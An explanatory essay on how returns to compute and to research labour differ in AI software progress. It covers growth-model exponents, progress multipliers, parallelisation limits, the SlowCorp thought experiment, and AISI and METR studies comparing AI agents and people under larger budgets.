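# How returns to compute differ from returns to labour in AI software progress

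## What counts as compute, labour and software progress?

AI software progress is improvement in algorithms, data and training methods that lets a given amount of computing power ("compute") yield a more capable AI system. It excludes gains from buying more or better chips. AI companies produce software progress with research labour, which is the thinking and coding behind new ideas, and compute, which researchers use to test those ideas. Economists and forecasters try to estimate how much each input adds. This has become more important as AI systems take over parts of the research, because those systems run on the same kind of chips as the experiments.

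A laboratory with ten times as many researchers and the same chips would have far more ideas but long waits to test them. If it instead had ten times as many chips and the same researchers, it could run more and larger experiments, but its staff would still have to think of them. Which change would speed up software progress more is an empirical question. The answer may also change once the researchers are programs that run on the chips, since the laboratory could then add researchers by buying chips.

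### Software progress and effective compute

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), software includes a model's architecture, the algorithm that trains it and the techniques for procuring good data. It also includes techniques used after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, prompting and "scaffolding" (the surrounding program that lets a model use tools or work through a task in steps). Many writers call improvements in all of these "algorithmic progress". An essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI suggests that this name is probably a misnomer, because better data may account for most of the gain.

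*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the level of software by algorithmic efficiency, A, which it defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The paper's example is GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Between 2019 and 2026, the training compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss (roughly, its error in predicting the next piece of text) fell by a factor of 700, so A rose by a factor of 700. The pace of software progress is the proportional growth rate of A.

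Effective compute is training compute multiplied by A. If A is 1 in 2019 and 700 in 2026, a model trained in 2026 with ten times GPT-2's training compute has 7,000 times GPT-2's effective compute. Matching that model with 2019 methods would take 7,000 times the compute used to train GPT-2.

Multiplying compute by a single number, A, assumes that a better method shifts the curve of capability against training compute to the left by the same amount at every scale. Some innovations help large training runs more than small ones, and for those the value of A depends on the scale at which it is measured. Pretraining loss is also a narrow measure of progress. Forethought gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a useful conversation. This was clearly progress, but a measure of training efficiency would mostly miss it. Forethought therefore counts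 a new capability as one "doubling" of software if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition is sensible but hard to apply.

### Three uses of compute

"Ten times the chips" is ambiguous because a company uses its chips for several purposes. Training compute (T) goes into the final training run of a released model. Experiment compute (E) goes into testing research ideas, including trial training runs whose models are never released. Inference compute (K) goes into running existing models. This includes serving customers, but here K mostly means compute for models that do research.

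Extra training compute gives the company more effective compute and makes the next model more capable, but it doesn't change A because the company hasn't learned anything. Extra experiment compute can raise A, after a delay, by letting researchers test more ideas or test them at a larger scale. Extra inference compute raises A only if AI systems do some of the research, in which case it acts as additional labour.

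Chips can move between these jobs. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model can afterwards run a great many copies. In 2025 Forethought put the number at probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second. A laboratory in that position decides how many researchers to employ every time it allocates its machines, and each machine that runs a researcher is one that does not run an experiment. (Companies publish little about how they divide their spending.)

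### Number, speed and quality of labour

Labour is also hard to measure. A headcount gives the number of researchers working at once, but not how fast each of them works or how good their ideas are. Distinguishing these matters little for a company that hires from roughly the same pool every year, but a great deal for AI systems, which can differ from people in number, speed and quality of ideas all at once.

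Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, consider the speed, number and quality of researchers separately. They imagine AI researchers who are 30 times as fast as a company's human staff, 30 times as numerous, and each as good as its best scientist, and they estimate the gain from each change in turn. A researcher who works 30 times faster has only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own working time, and so spends much more of that time short of experimental results. Adding researchers does not remove the need to do some steps in sequence, but the extra researchers can watch experiments as they run and stop the uninformative ones, design each test more carefully, or do work that takes little compute, such as theory. Better researchers help mainly by choosing experiments that teach them more. Kokotajlo and Lifland also lower their estimate because copies of one model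 share its blind spots, while a human staff is more varied.

Models of software progress usually combine all this into one quantity, L. For AI labour, Cunningham and colleagues multiply inference compute by a quality adjustment that rises with the model's capability. Counting running copies instead would be misleading. Forethought points out that the first systems able to do all of AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people.

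### Elasticity, and marginal as against average returns

Researchers and chips come in different units, so a comparison between them has to be proportional. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If one per cent more experiment compute raises the pace of software progress by 0.4 per cent, the elasticity of the pace with respect to experiment compute is 0.4. (The figure is invented, as are the other round numbers in this section's worked examples.)

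Elasticity compares a marginal return with an average one. Suppose that a laboratory with 10,000 chips finds 100 improvements a year. The average return is one improvement per hundred chips. If another hundred chips would bring only 0.4 of an improvement, the marginal return is 0.4 per hundred chips, and dividing the marginal return by the average gives the elasticity, 0.4. The two are easy to confuse in arguments about AI research. Without any chips the laboratory would find next to nothing, so in one sense all of its progress depends on compute. That says nothing about what the next chip is worth, and a laboratory that is deciding what to buy needs to know the latter. (It also needs prices: one per cent more chips may cost far more than one per cent more staff.)

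An elasticity strictly describes the effect of small changes, but the laboratory in the opening case is considering a tenfold increase in experiment compute. If the elasticity stayed at 0.4, that increase would raise the pace of progress by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. The elasticity with respect to compute could fall, however, if the shortage of people increasingly held back progress as compute grew and the number of staff stayed fixed.

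Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheap survey to estimate these quantities. It would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both doubled. If a manager expects twice the compute to make progress 30 per cent faster, that implies an average elasticity of about 0.38 over that doubling, because 2^0.38 is roughly 1.3.

### The law of motion for software

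Most models of software progress build on one equation:

growth of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the pace of software progress. R is research effort, a single input that combines labour and experiment compute, often through a CES function. This formula sets how far one can make up for a shortage of the other. The constant δ only fixes the scale, since research effort has no natural unit.

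The exponent λ is the parallelisation penalty. At λ = 1, doubling research effort R would double the pace, while at λ = 0.5 it would multiply the pace by about 1.4. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives the usual reason for expecting λ to be below 1: researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. This argument fits the number of researchers better than their speed. A researcher who works twice as fast can build the second project on the results of the first, whereas two researchers working side by side may both do the first project. A model that combines number and speed in the same L does not account for this difference.

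The exponent β, the difficulty parameter, describes how quickly further improvements become harder to find as A rises. It reflects the balance of two effects. Past discoveries can make researchers more productive, the "standing on shoulders" effect, but they also use up the easy ideas, which Jones compares to fishing in a pond with only a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. For a staff of fixed size, every doubling of A takes equally long if β = 0, and twice as long as the one before if β = 1. In a steeper toy example from Forethought, the first doubling of efficiency takes two research papers, the next takes six and the one after that eighteen. If researchers write papers at a constant rate, each doubling takes three times as long as the one before, which corresponds to a β of about 1.6.

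The equation comes from the study of whole economies. Several growth models of the early 1990s in effect set β at zero, which implies that a larger research workforce makes technology grow faster for good. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified model in which long-run growth depends on outside factors such as the growth of the population. With β above zero, a constant research effort produces an ever slower pace. For the pace to hold steady, R has to keep growing, at a rate that satisfies

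λ × growth of R = β × growth of A

If a laboratory multiplies its research effort by ten once, the pace of software progress jumps at first by a factor of 10^λ. The faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner, so the pace then falls back towards the rate that the ongoing growth of R can support. In the long run, the level of software still ends up higher than it would otherwise have been, by a factor of 10^(λ/β).

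An equation for national economies may not suit AI software. Forethought uses a closely related formula and concedes that most of the support for it is speculative or indirect. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that the exponents stay constant. The right-hand side also omits training compute, so using the equation means assuming that better methods do not depend on ever larger training runs.

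### The progress multiplier

AI assistance counts as extra labour, and forecasters often summarise its effect with the progress multiplier, which is the pace of software progress with AI help divided by the pace without it, at the same compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example that if one week of work with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. The comparison assumes that the company starts from the same software in both cases and does not significantly scale up its compute in either.

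The multiplier is usually smaller than the labour uplift, the factor by which AI raises the output of research labour alone. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code and six spent running and interpreting experiments. An assistant that doubles the engineers' output cuts the coding to two weeks. The project then takes eight weeks, so the pace rises by a factor of 1.25. Even if the coding took no time, the factor would be only about 1.7.

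Real laboratories work on several projects at once. While one team writes code, another team's experiment uses the chips, so faster coding does not simply fill idle machines. Kokotajlo and Lifland list several other ways it could help. A laboratory with very fast coders could give all its compute to the most valuable project for a while, since the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished. It could also find ways to run smaller experiments, catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early, and test more variables at once. If coding became about a hundred times faster, they guess that the resulting progress multiplier would be about 5.

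The law of motion leads to the same conclusion. Doubling L while E stays fixed less than doubles R, and the exponent λ then reduces the gain further.

Speeding up software progress speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor, because part of overall progress comes from larger training runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to training compute. On that assumption, if software progress became five times as fast and training compute kept growing as before, overall AI progress would become about three times as fast.

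## How do the returns to compute change when the researchers are AI systems?

With human researchers, extra chips only allow more experiments. Once AI systems do the research, the chips can also run more researchers, so extra compute should speed up software progress more after automation than before it. How much more depends largely on how well a growing number of copies of the AI systems can work in parallel.

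### The exponent on compute

Suppose that, at a given level of software, the pace of progress is proportional to

L^a · E^b

where L is research labour, E is experiment compute, and a and b are the elasticities of the pace with respect to each. This is the law of motion at a fixed A, with a CES function whose σ is 1 (the "Cobb–Douglas" form), so the elasticities are constant. If a company with human researchers multiplies its compute by c and keeps the same staff, E rises by a factor of c, L stays the same, and the pace rises by a factor of c^b.

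Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research, and that the company divides its chips between experiments and copies in the same proportion as before. Experiment compute again rises by a factor of c. So does the number of copies, but they partly duplicate one another's work, so labour rises only by a factor of c^p, with p somewhere between 0 and 1. The pace then rises by a factor of

(c^p)^a · c^b = c^(b + a·p)

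The exponent p is a parallelisation penalty, like λ in the law of motion, but p applies only to the number of researchers, while λ applies to labour and experiment compute together. L is proportional to researchers' speed, so doubling every researcher's speed would double L, while doubling the number of researchers would multiply it by 2^p.

Keeping the proportions fixed also gives the fastest progress under this formula. The best share of research compute to use for running copies is a·p/(b + a·p), however many chips the company has. With all three exponents at 0.5, that share is a third.

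Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated the effect of the reverse case, in which a company loses four fifths of its compute. He expects algorithmic progress to become about 2 times slower if the human staff stays fixed. If b were 0.5, the slowdown would be 5^0.5, or about 2.2 times. He also calculates b from survey figures behind *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, and gets 0.43, which implies a slowdown of almost exactly 2 times.

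Under full automation, Greenblatt expects the same fivefold cut in compute to slow progress by a factor of about 3.5, because the company loses researchers as well as experiments. He sets a, b and p all at 0.5, so the exponent is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and 5^0.75 is about 3.3. The survey figures give the same exponent, 0.43 for experiments plus 0.32 for parallel labour. He rounds up to 3.5 because he expects experiment compute to matter more once AI systems do everything, and because a company with fewer chips might also have to run its AI researchers more slowly or use worse ones.

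Setting 5^(b + a·p) equal to 3.5 gives an exponent of about 0.78, which implies a p of about 0.56 when a = b = 0.5. That is slightly higher than the 0.5 Greenblatt put in, because this p also includes the effects on speed and quality that the formula leaves out. All of these numbers are judgements, and nobody has tested them by cutting a company's compute. The answer depends a good deal on p, as the table shows for a = b = 0.5.

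| p | Exponent on compute | Slowdown from a fivefold cut | Speed-up from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as a fixed human staff) | 0.50 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

These are the immediate effects on the pace, which later falls back as the easy improvements run out.

### Limits on the value of more copies

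The formula treats p as a constant. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that p cannot be constant, because a company could then reach any pace of progress by running enough copies at once. In his example, a robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. At any given time, adding researchers beyond some number contributes nothing, so p is effectively zero past that point. Trammell calls the tools that raise this limit "parallelisation technology", and cites Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example.

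In AI research the ceiling has two main causes. First, some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any of them shorter. Second, researchers have to make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Shared blind spots make this harder for copies of one model. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies are easier to coordinate than people, since a new one can start with everything the others know and immediately read their code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large but limited one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

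Researchers have barely studied where the ceiling lies. Assuming a p of 0.5 may be reasonable for a fivefold change in compute, but it is much less safe for a thousandfold change.

More copies also add less while people still have to do part of the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a range of tasks, of which AI systems can do only some. The tasks are complements, and his central value for the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.61. Suppose that AI systems can do half of the tasks, and that people concentrate on the other half. By his formula, copies equivalent to ten times the human staff would raise research output to about 4.3 times what the staff could produce alone. A hundred times the staff would raise it to 5.5 times, and an unlimited number of copies to only 5.9 times. If AI systems could do 90 per cent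 of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. Until automation is nearly complete, then, the value of extra inference compute depends heavily on which tasks the models can do at all. (The model leaves out experiment compute, which could impose a limit of its own.)

AI companies are now somewhere between the human case and full automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The statement did not include the share itself, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what any company spends on inference for research.

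### Using compute to improve each researcher

A company can use its extra inference compute to make each copy faster, by giving it more hardware, instead of running more copies, although this usually uses the chips less efficiently. The parallelisation penalty doesn't apply to speed, so if a company could turn chips into speed one for one, the exponent on compute would be b + a instead of b + a·p. The possible speedup is limited because a language model generates each word only after the one before it.

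The company can also let each copy reason for longer, or have it make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. How much this helps on a single task has to be measured separately. Finally, the company can use the compute to train a better model. Training and inference compute can partly replace each other. A company can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on the outputs of a larger one, to reach the same performance with less inference compute. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts let a less thoroughly trained model reach the same result with more inference compute.

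Cunningham and colleagues write the trade-off between the quality of AI researchers and their number as

effective AI labour = C^γ · K

where K is inference compute and C is the capability of the model. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and set C equal to e^ECI. On this scale γ is about 0.15 to 0.3. One more ECI point is then worth as much as 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute.

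Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over those 16 points, the formula implies that the same inference compute supplies between 11 and 120 times as much research labour. That range is too wide to be much use for forecasting. Cunningham and colleagues take γ from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson. They warn that it is out of date and that the calculation combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

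A more basic objection is that the formula makes the quality and number of researchers fully interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that under this kind of assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible for research as a whole. He finds it more plausible within a single task, where a company might get the same result from one excellent attempt or several cheap ones. This suggests that the formula is safer for comparing models with similar ECI scores than models many points apart.

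### Train once, deploy many

Epoch AI uses a trade-off of this kind to argue that AI labour has increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the chips produce more than twice the output. A company can train a model once and then run any number of copies, so it can spend far more on training that model than anyone could spend on educating one person. With twice the chips, it can run twice as many copies, and each copy can also be better because the training run was larger.

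The argument rests on two assumptions. For a given model, twice the inference compute produces twice the output. And if a company cuts training compute by a factor of x, it can restore the output by multiplying inference compute by x^q, for some constant q. (Epoch AI uses the letter c for this constant.) Together they imply that

output is proportional to K · T^q

because one can trade all of the training compute T for inference compute, which turns K into K · T^q, and output rises in direct proportion to inference compute. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that q is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Take a company that uses 10^26 operations for training and another 10^26 for inference. If it doubles either one, output doubles. If it doubles both, output becomes four times as large for twice the total compute.

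Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues roughly fit this. The elasticity of C with respect to training compute is about 6.5 in their estimates, and 6.5 times γ is between 1 and 2. However, the study by Villalobos and Atkinson was part of Epoch AI's work on this trade-off, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

Epoch AI notes several limits to its argument. In practice, companies can trade training for inference only over a few orders of magnitude. This doesn't defeat the argument, because a company that scales both together never has to move far from its present ratio. But the gains must eventually stop, because every unit of output takes some minimum amount of compute. For example, no model can produce an original token (a word or part of a word) with less than roughly one operation, so beyond some amount of training the model stops getting usefully better at a given task. Epoch AI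 also assumes that prices stay constant as output grows.

For research there is a further problem, which is that twice as many copies do not produce twice as much progress. One can combine the two ideas by applying the parallelisation penalty to effective labour as a whole, so that L is proportional to (K · T^q)^p. If a company multiplies experiment, inference and training compute by c, the pace then rises by a factor of

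c^(b + a·p·(1 + q))

With a, b and p at 0.5 and q at 1, the exponent is 1, so ten times the compute would make progress ten times as fast, compared with 5.6 times as fast from copies alone. This calculation is only an illustration. It probably penalises quality too heavily, since a better researcher does not duplicate anybody's work, but it also assumes that a trade-off from other tasks holds for research. The gain from training also comes later, because the company can start new copies as soon as the chips arrive but has to wait for a new model.

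### Faster researchers against more researchers

Both terms that automation adds to the exponent contain a, the elasticity of the pace with respect to labour. Nobody has observed a company whose labour suddenly grew fiftyfold while its compute stayed the same. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) approaches the question with three imaginary companies. All three have the same total compute, measured in years of work by an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia.

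| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier AI company | Usual mix at a fast-growing frontier AI company | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

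NormalCorp represents a frontier AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person, so each gets 50 years of working time in a calendar year. SlowCorp's employees work 50 times slower than NormalCorp's.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. They argue that if SlowCorp's loss of labour makes progress at least ten times slower, a comparable gain should make it at least ten times faster, and their best guess for AutomatedCorp is 20 times. Somebody who thinks that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp can consistently expect little from automation. But the belief that SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp hardly any faster needs explaining, since it implies that present-day researchers happen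 to be at just the point where more labour stops helping.

Most of the gain comes from speed. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the penalty for numbers gets worse as a company grows, with p falling from 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people to 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. A 50-fold increase from 4,000 to 200,000 researchers is then worth only as much as a 3.2-fold increase in speed. If the pace of progress scales as L^0.5, making researchers 50 times faster speeds up progress about 7 times, while having 50 times as many speeds it up by a further factor of 1.8. Together they make progress nearly 13 times faster, and better researchers would have to account for the rest of the guessed factor of 20. If the company then ran ten times as many copies, the additional labour would speed up progress by only another factor of 1.4 at a p of 0.3.

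Greenblatt and Lifland discuss why the two steps might not mirror each other. One reason is that a company today presumably balances its spending on staff and chips, so a large move away from that balance in either direction could be wasteful. They compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. They doubt that this imbalance matters much for AI, because the compute available for research has grown by a factor of more than ten million since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and researchers have kept finding uses for it. They also imagine slow aliens who naturally work at SlowCorp's speed. To the aliens, the step up to NormalCorp would look just like automation, and they would be wrong to conclude that they were already near the limit.

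In the comments on *Slow corporations*, one reader objects that SlowCorp is a misleading mirror image because it has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and today's methods suit a very different ratio. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated much of its routine testing. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less than a company new to these conditions. The objection is serious because it reduces the tenfold loss that the argument starts from, though the commenter admits to having no idea by how much.

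Another commenter could not set aside the hardware. Half a billion chips cannot do in a week what 200,000 can do in 50 years, because using ten times as many chips does not make a training run ten times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this and imagine that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times faster. That removes the problem in principle, but it is hard to know how much weight to give an intuition about such a company.

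Another objection is that the largest training runs since AlexNet have grown along with total compute, so the number of experiments close to that size may have grown very little. If those are the experiments that matter, the history since AlexNet does not show what happens when labour becomes abundant and experiments stay scarce.

Other commenters accept the comparison but expect smaller gains. One suggests that a thousand research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times over, and thinks a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. The reply is that duplication reduces only the gain from having more researchers. Even with a p of 0.4, fifty times as many researchers would be worth about a fivefold increase in speed, and AutomatedCorp would still have its fiftyfold increase in speed as well. But speed may also have diminishing returns. Another commenter describes an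 AI workforce as more people with more time to think between experiments, and suspects that extra thought about an experiment's design soon stops helping. If so, the value of a falls as researchers become faster, and the step up to AutomatedCorp brings a smaller gain than the step up from SlowCorp did.

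## Do AI systems gain more than people from a larger budget on a single task?

The evidence so far mostly suggests that AI systems gain less from longer or repeated attempts at a task than people gain from extra time and money. In the few direct comparisons, AI systems do better on small budgets and people do better on large ones, though newer models gain more from large budgets than older models did. If AI systems gained more than people, that would be a reason to expect compute to matter more once AI systems do the research.

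### Newer models and larger token budgets

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measured how much models improve when they can use more tokens on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises the results, and McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe most of the experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

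The main experiment tested three successive Claude Opus models from Anthropic and three GPT-5 models from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, which covered software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. It attempted every task ten times, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When an attempt outgrew the model's context window, the model's own summary replaced the earlier steps. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was correct. In half of the attempts the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that the system had saved the answer. AISI also used results from two earlier cybersecurity tests, a set of 71 hacking puzzles and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network,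 with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens.

Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On mathematics and academic tasks the gain was about 22 per cent, although the limit for the academic questions was only 5 million tokens.

The software gains are less dramatic than they sound, because many published tests already allow several million tokens. On TerminalBench, going from the most generous published limit of about 7 million tokens to AISI's limit of 10 million added only 1.3 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 points, but AISI used only twelve problems. On HealthBench, which grades answers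 to medical questions, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent (a model that works through a task in steps, usually with tools) can check its own work, for example by running code.

Even where scores keep rising, each further gain takes more tokens than the last. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a common pattern in which the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. If going from 1 to 10 million tokens adds ten percentage points, the next ten points take another 90 million. The gains can still be large. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59 per cent when the budget rose from 10 to 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

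The largest effect was on the cyber time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For frontier models, it rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A twentyfold increase in tokens therefore lengthened the horizon sevenfold, which implies an elasticity of about 0.65. Progress also appeared faster with the larger budget. Among models from the past year, the trend in the horizon was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a horizon that doubled every five months on the small budget would double roughly every three on the large one.

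One reason is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking puzzles, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one with the time a skilled person would take. The number of tokens rose with human time to a power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that would take a person ten times as long needed five to ten times as many tokens. The simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

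However, budget can't have been the only obstacle, because then twenty times the tokens should have made the horizon at least twenty times as long. The exponent is also provisional. AISI describes the supporting work as forthcoming, and its rounded examples (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week) seem to imply an exponent above 1.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved tasks that older ones never did and, on most benchmarks, succeeded more consistently. The newer models used fewer tokens to solve a given task on only four of the six benchmarks in this analysis. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite, and again describes the supporting work as forthcoming.

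All of this compares newer models with older ones. AISI did not give people a range of budgets on the same tasks, so its results do not show that AI systems gain more from a larger budget than people would.

If the number of tokens an agent needs grows no faster than the time a person needs, and the price per token stays the same, longer tasks do not make the agent more expensive relative to a person. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50 per cent time horizon for roughly 3 per cent of the human cost, and that this share has not risen. Toby Ord has pointed out that if the cost of running the best agents grew faster than their time horizons, they would become less competitive with people even as they managed longer tasks. But these are average costs for tasks that agents can already do. They don't show what another thousand dollars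 would achieve on a problem that an agent has already worked on for a week.

### Spending the same money on agents and people

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compares agents and people more directly in *Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026), published in July 2026. It plots improvement on an optimisation problem against the money spent, with one curve for an agent and another for people. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two curves cross. An agent achieves more than people below that budget and less above it.

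METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

To estimate what an improvement costs in human labour, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The contributors had spent about 142 hours on these changes, which added up to a 9.8 per cent speed-up. A language model estimated the hours behind the other records from the code and discussions. METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58 because the model had underestimated the hours the two contributors reported. This gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent of speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

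This figure leaves out the contributors' spending on computing, but including it would make little difference. The two contributors each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across 25 records, or around $300 a record in total, compared with about $3,600 of labour. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The cost of a 1 per cent improvement stayed roughly constant as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which corresponds to a difficulty parameter β of about zero in the law of motion. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

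METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and experiments over five days, with 32 H100s available. Because training times vary from run to run, METR timed the agents' solutions again afterwards. The apparent progress of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, was noise, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 per cent.

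These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

By METR's central estimate, people gain far more than agents from a large budget. Raising the budget from $3,300 to $10,000 would pay for another 2.7 percentage points of human improvement, more than either agent achieved in its whole run. The newer agents kept improving as their spending reached thousands of dollars, but their progress grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, while human progress grew in proportion to spending.

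The agents' improvements were also less useful than their timings suggest. The competition's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. He called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs", but he liked a faster data-loading method that GPT-5.5 had found by studying its training logs.

Some features of the study put the agents at a disadvantage. The starting record already included improvements by other agents, so some of the easy improvements had presumably been made. The estimate of human cost leaves out most background reading and thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year. Including that time would raise the human cost and lengthen the agents' horizons. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup kept the chips running continuously.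 METR expects a more efficient setup to make the agents cheaper but not to change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' curves were already fairly flat where they met the human line.

One competition is weak evidence for a general conclusion, and newer models, such as Claude Opus 5, have come out since. The measure may also stop working as models improve. In a separate note on metrics, METR (2026) explains that an expenditure horizon is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes and has no finite value once agents do better at every budget. One could then compare how much people and agents spend to reach the same score.

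### Short and long budgets since 2024

METR had seen the same pattern in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems from 2024. Agents scored higher than human experts on short budgets, but the experts overtook them on long ones. The agents ran on models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best models, so the point where people overtook them is only of historical interest.

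Agents can now use much longer budgets, but their progress still slows down. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied programming contests in which entrants spend 10 to 14 days submitting improving solutions to one problem. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on the problem from one past contest and rated their progress for up to 72 hours. The agents improved quickly and then levelled off before their runs ended, while the human entrants kept improving for days and the top ten eventually overtook both agents.

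This comparison uses time instead of money, and only one contest measured people and agents over the same length of time. It also uses the best contestants, who are more likely than others to have improved late. It is good evidence that excellent people can keep making progress after current agents stop improving, but weaker evidence about a typical researcher.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents learn as they work. They compared long sessions with repeatedly starting from scratch and keeping the best attempt. The best of ten such attempts beats a single further attempt with odds of ten to one, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. Across fourteen problems, four agent systems often improved faster than this baseline at first, but all four were improving more slowly than it by the time they had used 100 million tokens. This may be because agents commit early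 to one approach and then struggle to abandon it.

Some of the slowdown therefore comes from how agents use a budget. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three independent sessions. Their ratings imply that this would beat one long session about 82 per cent of the time, and ten short sessions about 89 per cent of the time. McFadyen and colleagues found that the best division varies by task. Splitting a budget ten ways raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from 42 to 61 per cent, but made little difference on FrontierMath or SWE-Bench Pro. (These figures count a success if any of the ten attempts is right, so in practice somebody or something still has to recognise the right one.)

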